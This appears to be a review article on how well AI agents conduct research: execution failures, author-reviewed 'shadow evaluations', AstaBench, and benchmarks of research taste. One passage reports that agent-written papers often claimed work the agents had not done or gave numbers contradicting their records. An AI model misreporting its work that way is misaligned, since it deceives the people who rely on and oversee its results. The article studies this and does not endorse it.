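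The researchers conclude that execution was a stronger bottleneck than ideas. The test used very few runs, and the hint did raise the score on the materials-science task from a previous best of 0.49 to 0.83. Still, an agent that fails with a proven idea has trouble with execution. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports a similar result, with three of four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper automatically failing during implementation or evaluation.

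Some failures involved both execution and strategy. In one run, Claude Code kept waiting for a training program that had crashed. The program's log stopped changing at 12:57 p.m., and Claude Code checked it at least six times over the next eight hours. It noticed that the log's timestamp had not changed, but guessed that the computer was delaying the output. It needed strategy to decide after an hour that something was wrong, and execution to find the bug.

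These results are for models from 2025. Since then, a one-sentence hint has given Claude Opus 5 most of the benefit of a full-length run on AutoResearchExam, so execution has probably become less of a problem.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, gives agents neither a method nor a scorer. The researchers took one central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers or have learned them in training. It worked on each question and wrote its own paper, which an author of the original then reviewed like a conference submission. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation.

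One question was whether the "personas" of language models (their stable patterns of behaviour) can be measured and controlled as positions in a space of traits. The agent had to change a model's behaviour by altering its weights, test whether the traits could be combined, and check the effect on at least one behaviour the agent had not trained directly.

The other question concerned models such as TabPFN, which classify rows of a table using some labelled examples. These models become less accurate, without warning, when new data differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off only when a change in the data reduced accuracy, and that would work without the correct labels for the new data.

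Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had a $3,000 budget for model fees, credits for renting GPUs, and full internet access. The agent was told that reviewers would judge its paper by the NeurIPS criteria. It could get drafts reviewed by a copy of itself and by three outside AI reviewing tools.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and dealt with nearly every technical problem by themselves, including a fault that kept crashing four rented machines. The researchers had to fix one bug in OpenClaw. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. Before the runs, nine of the eleven expert collaborators who answered a question about likely problems had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

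### The authors' reviews

| | Personas | Alarm for table models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

An overall score of 2 means "reject" and 1 means "strong reject". Both reviewers thought the agents' literature searches were good, and noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. The persona paper also found that training a model on the style of a badly behaved AI did not make it behave badly more generally, which its reviewer considered significant.

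The main objections were to the choice of experiments and the conclusions. The persona agent picked its five main traits by hand, with no principle behind the choice. It trained the model on text full of words typical of a trait, then measured the trait mostly by counting those words, which could make its control over the model look better than it was.

The other agent tried several internal signals from the model, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no such signal could give an advantage. The reviewer called this "proof by example", because a handful of failures can't rule out every alternative. He did agree, from experience, that these signals didn't work.

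This second paper shows how much difference an expert judge can make. The agent also proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions, and it outperformed two published detectors on data the agent had artificially altered. A benchmark that scored detectors on those data would have recorded a success. The expert reviewer noticed that the alarm was essentially an existing method and that the agent had written its own version of a competitor instead of using the available code. The reviewer also noticed that the alarm did much worse on data with natural changes, where its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1).

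A scorer can't detect any of this unless someone has anticipated it. It gives a known method as much credit as a new one, and it measures results only on the data its designers chose. An expert can reject work for reasons nobody wrote down in advance, which suits open-ended research better but makes the verdict harder to check.

### Early commitment and few second thoughts

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs to find out how the projects went wrong. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and three candidate methods. It tried the first, saw encouraging results and stopped exploring after five hours without testing the other two. The other agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then committed to writing a paper about why they had failed.

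Both agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis and rejected it after a small test on artificial or hand-picked data. They did the same with the next one, and so moved steadily towards less interesting claims, although a larger experiment might have supported one of the better ideas.

The agents did not change direction in response to criticism. In fifteen rounds of review, their own reviewer never recommended accepting a paper. It raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents usually responded by narrowing a claim or adding a caveat. They could start fresh copies of themselves with no knowledge of the failed approach, but they rarely used them to begin again, though they used them for other jobs. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

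The agents had plenty of resources left for a second attempt. Each spent less than half of its $3,000. The agent working on table models declared its work complete several hours before the original deadline. During the extra day, it produced another draft that its own reviewer rejected.

A repeat of the table-model project used GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex. Unlike the Opus agent, this one ran short of money. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one at a larger scale. It did find a dataset with natural changes, which the Opus agent had mostly done without, but it also produced no new method and ended with a negative result. This makes it less likely that the failures came from OpenClaw or from Opus alone.

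### What two reviews can establish

Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. An agent that could write an acceptable paper for half of all such questions would still fail on both of two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5). The study is more useful as evidence of how these projects failed.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months developing their own answers. The reviewer of the persona paper said in a side comment that it "basically misses the point of our paper". His own paper was partly about searching the space of traits for new personas, an aim that the question given to the agent had not mentioned. He said he would leave the comment out of a formal review, but expectations from his own work could still have affected his scores.

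Other possible biases come from the research team. The reviewers were also co-authors of the study, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and have published the reviews. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, that they want people with opposing views on the core team for later rounds.

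Blind review would remove some of these problems but has others. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions in 2014 and 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the one that is accepted. The one paper that came out of Trehan and Chopra's four attempts was accepted by a venue that required AI systems as first authors, so its acceptance is weak evidence of how other venues would judge it.

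Some of the evidence against the agents is objective. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The logs also record the abandoned plans and unspent money.

The study's greatest weakness is that it has no human comparison. The original authors had months and far more GPU time for their training runs, although the agents had to answer only one question from each paper. A capable researcher new to the topic might also have written a poor paper in six days. In a fairer test, such researchers would get the same question and budget, and the original authors would review all the papers without knowing who wrote them.

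### Coding and end-to-end discovery

AstaBench lets researchers compare progress on whole projects with progress on their parts. It has more than 2,400 scientific research problems in four categories: literature, coding and execution, data analysis, and end-to-end discovery. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released it in August 2025 and tested newer models on it in spring 2026.

In the first round, the best agent scored about 53% overall but fully completed only 3% of the hardest end-to-end tasks. It often got 60% to 70% of the steps right. An agent with an independent 70% chance of completing each step of a ten-step project will complete all ten only 2.8% of the time (0.7<sup>10</sup>). A low completion rate can therefore come from ordinary errors accumulating over many steps, without any special weakness in planning.

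Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports that the top overall score had risen to 58.0% by April 2026. The best scores rose substantially in coding and in end-to-end discovery, which covers whole research projects, but only moderately in the other two categories.

However, the two skills did not always improve together. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 10.2 points higher than Opus 4.6 in end-to-end discovery, a relative gain of 17% that implies a rise from about 60 to 70, but it did slightly worse in coding and execution. GPT-5.5 led the new models in coding and data analysis but was weak on end-to-end work. Its overall score was 52.9%, 5.1 points below that of Opus 4.7.

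The gain in end-to-end discovery may not reflect better strategy. Opus 4.7 took 54% more steps than Opus 4.6 and cost 65% more on these tasks, so it may have finished more of the work by persisting longer. A Claude model also judges this category, which could bias the scores towards other Claude models. The hardest tasks supply a research idea, which the agent must carry through to code and a report. This leaves less to the agent's judgment than the shadow evaluations did, which may help explain why agents can improve on AstaBench and still fail to answer an open question.

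### Newer agents on open questions

In the autumn of 2026, agents still failed to meet standards set by scientists. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a benchmark built with scientists at US national laboratories. Each scientist contributed an unpublished direction for following up their own work and the conditions an acceptable paper must meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, in fields from plasma physics to scientific machine learning, and none of the 135 papers met every condition. An integrity check also failed 114 of them, most often for claiming work the agent had not done or giving numbers that contradicted its records.

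A judgment based on written conditions is easier to repeat than an ordinary review. But requiring a paper to meet all of them is strict, and readers can't tell from a count of zero whether a paper narrowly missed or was worthless.

A much larger experiment suggests that agents are better at checking research than at having new ideas. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes 936 agents that wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks, on topics chosen by people at 35 laboratories. Few of the ideas were new, but in the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

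### Poor strategy, a missing scorer or unstated standards

Unstated standards explain only a small part of the rejections in the shadow evaluations. The agents knew the page limit and the review criteria. The agent working on table models had also read in its research question that the contribution should depend on what is special about those models, but its final alarm used only predictions, so it would work with many other kinds of classifier.

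The missing scorer probably matters more. Opus 4.8, the model used in both rejected projects, roughly matched the best human attempts on TasteVal, where it could measure its progress. Hiding TasteVal's scorer roughly halved Opus 5's efficiency. The shadow evaluations also required a new contribution and a readable paper, so the comparison with TasteVal is loose, but the gap between Opus 4.8's results on the two is large.

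Reviews were a poor substitute for a score. They identified problems but listed fatal ones alongside minor ones, and they couldn't show whether an untested direction would work better. An agent can improve a program by keeping whatever raises the score, but it has no equivalent rule for using written criticism. However, the GPT-5 agent on ResearchGym had a scorer and still failed, so a score does not make up for weak ideas and unreliable code.

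Even without a score, the agents in the shadow evaluations had enough information to make better choices: they had skipped planned experiments, every internal review was negative, and most of their money was left. Poor strategy therefore best explains these two failures, and the lack of a scorer made it harder to correct. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about what to call the weakness. Some describe it as a lack of creativity, others as getting locked into an early belief.

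A better scaffold might supply some of the missing judgment, as it did on Kaggle and AutoLab. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of *Nature*'s report on the study, includes an outside expert's view that tighter constraints on the agent would solve some of the problems. Kirgis and colleagues had already tried a few such constraints. They told the agents not to begin writing for 48 hours, but allowed a second agent to waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. Both agents still committed early. They also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after trial runs, and it made sweeping changes based on a single example.

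Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation on more papers with Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They could not use Fable 5 as the research agent in the first round because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. No author-reviewed repeat with the stronger models appears to have been published, so it is unknown whether the models that now beat experts at choosing experiments can also judge when to abandon a project's main idea.

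## Judging which research ideas are worth testing

Both agents in the shadow evaluations dropped their most ambitious ideas after a small test. To avoid that mistake, a researcher needs some sense of which ideas deserve more effort before the results are in. Deciding which ideas to pursue is the earliest strategic choice in a project and the hardest to score, because there is no result yet to check it against. TasteVal supplies the problem, so it doesn't test this choice.

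Other studies have assessed this kind of judgment by three standards: whether a judge agrees with experts, whether the small experiments it favors prove useful, and whether ideas lead to good papers when people carry them out in full. Models propose many worthwhile ideas, but there is little evidence that they can identify the best ones. Experts also have trouble with this, agreeing with each other only slightly more often than chance when they judge untested ideas alone.

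### Ideas before and after people tried them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to each propose one new way of prompting language models. The researchers had ten days and spent an average of 5.5 hours. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked on the same seven topics. For each topic, it looked up related papers, produced 4,000 rough ideas, removed duplicates and ranked the roughly 200 that remained. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style so that the wording would not reveal their source.

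Seventy-nine experts reviewed the proposals on scales from 1 to 10. They rated the model's ideas as more novel than the researchers' (5.64 against 4.84). The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility and slightly higher overall, but neither difference was significant. The comparison may favor the model, because most of the researchers came up with their idea on the spot. On average, they placed it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

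A good research idea should also work when someone tries it. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the human ones. The researchers chose their topics but received an idea at random, without knowing whether a person or the model had written it. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method, and spent an average of 103 hours on each project. Each then wrote a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing the ideas' sources.

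The table gives the average scores of these 43 ideas before and after the experiments.

| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| Model's ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |
| Researchers' ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Researchers' ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the researchers' ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas ended up with lower scores, but the difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. The study therefore shows that the model's advantage disappeared, but it does not establish that the researchers' ideas were better.

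Chance may explain part of the drop. In the first study, expected effectiveness scores averaged about 5.5 for the model's ideas and 5.1 for the researchers'. The follow-up happened to include model ideas that had scored above their group's average and human ideas that had scored below theirs, and new reviewers would tend to score both sets closer to those averages. But this could account for at most about 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference between the two groups' changes in effectiveness scores.

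Most of the rest of the gap seems to come from what the reviewers could see. Without results, they often assumed a method would work. One reviewer called an idea worthy of any conference, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers with access to results noticed weak comparisons, high computing costs and gains too small to matter. Some of the model's ideas had also included more work than anyone was likely to do. Six of them included studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusion. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) attributes the gap to both the ideas and the people judging them.

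An idea's early reviews barely predicted its later ones. The correlation between early and later overall scores was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the researchers'. The correlation between excitement scores for the model's ideas was −0.32, but with 24 ideas even that could be chance.

The early scores were very noisy, so these correlations do not prove that experts lack foresight. In the first study, Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and measured how often the groups agreed on whether the idea belonged near the top or the bottom. They agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Scores that vary this much between reviewers can't predict anything well, so a few experts' scores for an untested idea are a poor guide to how good the finished paper will be.

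Both studies cover short prompting projects and a single model from 2024. Newer models can also test their own ideas and learn from the results, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in the speedrun search from *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. But when the same paper used reinforcement learning instead of search, the average idea improved while the best ones did not, and the models settled on safe, simple ideas.

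### Agreement among safety researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship program, tried to collect expert preferences reliable enough to test models against. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety projects, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5.

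Four researchers judged each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure reliability, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair:

- When the researchers had worked alone, they agreed 53% of the time.
- After the discussions, they agreed 49% of the time.
- Counting only judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about after discussion, agreement was 68%.
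- When the two proposals' scores also differed by at least two points, it was 83% for proposals on the same question and 79% for proposals on different questions.

Discussion helped only when researchers already felt strongly confident beforehand. These researchers agreed with the others 59% of the time. In the recorded conversations, the main cause of disagreement seemed to be different expectations about what would work in 23% of cases, and the different weight people gave to importance, feasibility and novelty in 21%. In another 17%, somebody had misread the proposal.

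The benchmark uses only pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. No proposal appears more than ten times. This leaves 92 pairs, on which other researchers agree with the preferred answer an estimated 77% of the time. Often nobody else had scored both proposals in a pair, so the estimate combines scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

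Filtering makes the answers more reliable but also changes what the benchmark measures. It removes the close calls and gives more influence to researchers who tend to be confident. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 preferred answers.

Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, the best result among 19 models. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Claude Opus 5 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would reach 60% about half the time. Fable 5's result may not be just luck, since its score rose with reasoning effort, from 48% to 60%, and rose by as much when the model scored proposals one at a time.

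The models did poorly partly because they didn't follow the instructions, which said to ignore how well a proposal answered the question it was written for. They often based their choice on that anyway. When Fable 5 could see the questions, it scored 69% on pairs of proposals written for different questions and 31% on pairs written for the same one. Hiding the question raised its same-question score to 47%. There are only 18 same-question pairs, so the 31% and 47% are rough.

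A more basic objection is that both the researchers and the models had little basis for their judgments. For every 15 proposals, the researchers spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion, an average of ten minutes per proposal. The models answered from the text of the proposals, without searching the literature or discussing their choices.

Before discussion, researchers who were strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart agreed with others only 59% of the time on pairs of proposals from different questions. Fable 5 did at least as well on such pairs, though the two figures cover different sets of them. The benchmark therefore shows that the best model did worse than researchers who had discussed their views, but not that it did worse than a researcher judging alone.

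In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also ran a less formal test. They picked two of 40 model-written proposals and entered them in a real selection meeting for research projects. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. One came last and the other 37th out of 74. Two proposals can't establish much, but busy experts did rank one model-written idea, chosen with human help, in the middle of the field.

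### Experiments that agents chose and ranked

In rTaste, Kanke tested models' judgment against results instead of opinions. Agents propose five small experiments and rank them. In October 2026, six models worked from seven language-processing papers, all less than three months old so that little follow-up work existed. Each model worked on every paper twice, once as a single agent and once as a team of copies. For each experiment, the model set a numerical threshold and estimated the chance that the result would pass it.

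A provider blocked one model's requests on one paper, which left 415 experiments. Separate coding agents had up to 45 minutes on one GPU for each experiment, regardless of its rank, and delivered results for 412. Three models then audited the results, judging whether the code matched the proposal, whether the evidence was valid and how valuable the finding was. Two models also searched for earlier work on the same question.

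By these standards, 194 of the 415 experiments were sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. The agents were better at taking obvious next steps. Of all the experiments, 44% matched a follow-up that models had listed after reading only the paper. On one paper, all eight separate attempts by the four larger models began with the same check of a mathematical argument.

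The ranking results are less encouraging. The experiment an agent ranked first was the auditors' favorite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But always picking the experiment the agent had written first would have done about as well. The agent's ranking beat that rule by 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15. A fresh copy of the model that saw only the paper and the five proposals also chose about as well as the agent that had designed them.

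The agents may still have had some judgment. The experiments they wrote first also beat a random pick, so they may have thought of the better ones earlier. Ranking the experiments afterwards added no measurable benefit, partly because the agents mostly kept the original order. In 47% of cases, their top choice was the experiment they had written first.

The experiments written first also tended to be more obvious. 61% of them matched the lists of obvious follow-ups, compared with 35% of those written fifth. The agents also preferred experiments that were more likely to succeed. First choices passed their thresholds 47% of the time, compared with 29% for last choices.

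The auditors shared this preference, mostly because an experiment that passed its threshold tended to give clearer evidence. Some of the agreement between agents and auditors may therefore come from both preferring safe experiments. A researcher with good judgment might instead choose an experiment that will probably fail but would change many people's minds if it worked.

One test gives some reason to trust the audits. On one of the papers, Kanke had another model plant a defect in a copy of each of ten experiments. The auditors caught eight of the ten defects and raised no false alarms about the originals. They agreed moderately well on how valuable a result was but poorly on whether the code followed the proposal. Of the two models that checked novelty, one labeled 387 of the 415 experiments distinct from earlier work, and the other only 298.

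Models made all these judgments, and two of the three auditors were also among the models under study. No human researchers ranked the same experiments or proposed their own, so it is unclear whether 38% is a good result. People's rankings might also be no better than the order in which they thought of their ideas. The agents knew that all five experiments would run, so they had little reason to think hard about the ranking.

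### Why the standard matters

The three standards can rank the same judge very differently. Suppose a judge has to choose one of three ideas:

- A prompting method sounds original but turns out to be no better than a simple alternative.
- A control experiment tests a published claim and gives a clear, fairly predictable answer within an hour.
- A change to a training procedure sounds dull and shows nothing in a short test, but brings a solid improvement after three months of work.

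Experts who read the proposals might prefer the prompting method, auditors of short experiments would favor the control experiment, and reviewers of finished projects would favor the training change. A judge who picked the prompting method would get full marks if graded against the experts' choice and none if graded against either of the others.

The studies contain signs of this problem. In the first of the two prompting studies, reviewers' overall scores for untested ideas correlated strongly with excitement (r = 0.85) and novelty (r = 0.73) but barely with feasibility (r = 0.10). In TASTE, the safety researchers also tended to prefer proposals that models rated as more novel (r = 0.36 with Fable 5's ratings). Fable 5's own choices correlated much less with novelty (r = 0.12) and much more with importance (r = 0.75). Giving more weight to novelty might raise its benchmark score, but it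 could also make it worse at choosing ideas that work when tested. In the prompting studies, the model-generated ideas that reviewers had found novel were disappointing once people tried them.

A judge's score also depends on how consistent the human verdicts it is compared with are. Si and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rank ideas in their first study. When they gave it pairs of conference papers, rewritten as proposals, it picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71% of the time. On the untested ideas, it matched the reviewers' verdicts only 53% of the time. Agreement among human reviewers fell similarly, from 72% for submissions to the same conference to 56% for untested ideas. Much of the drop in the model's score therefore probably comes from disagreement among reviewers, although the tests are not identical and the model may have seen some of the papers in training.

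Even within one study, which models do best can depend on the criterion. In Kanke's study, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that were non-obvious and went beyond the paper. But the models that reviewed the results recommended a larger study more often for experiments by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

*IdeaTaste* compares models' proposals with the work that research communities later published. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. They reached about 26% of the human level at matching the literature that 2026 papers cited, and 18% at matching those papers' ideas. The proposals often shared the researchers' tasks and methods but rarely their concrete plans. This standard doesn't rely on quick opinions or require new experiments. However, it gives no credit for good ideas that nobody pursued, and it rewards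 predicting what will be fashionable.

Carrying out ideas in full gives the strongest evidence of their quality, but people took about 4,400 hours to do this for 43 ideas. Even then, the final scores were reviewers' opinions. Small audited experiments are far cheaper, and five cost about $15 when a single agent proposes them, but they can't test an idea that needs months of work. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) points out that execution is most useful as a test when a problem has a checkable goal and a feasible experiment. Some safety research concerns AI systems that don't exist yet, so expert opinion may be the only way to judge it.

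For ideas that are cheap to test, Kanke suggests giving an agent a fixed research budget to divide among its own experiments and letting it revise the plan after the first results. Human researchers would get the same budget, which would provide the missing comparison with people. A poor choice would use up money that could have been spent on a better experiment.
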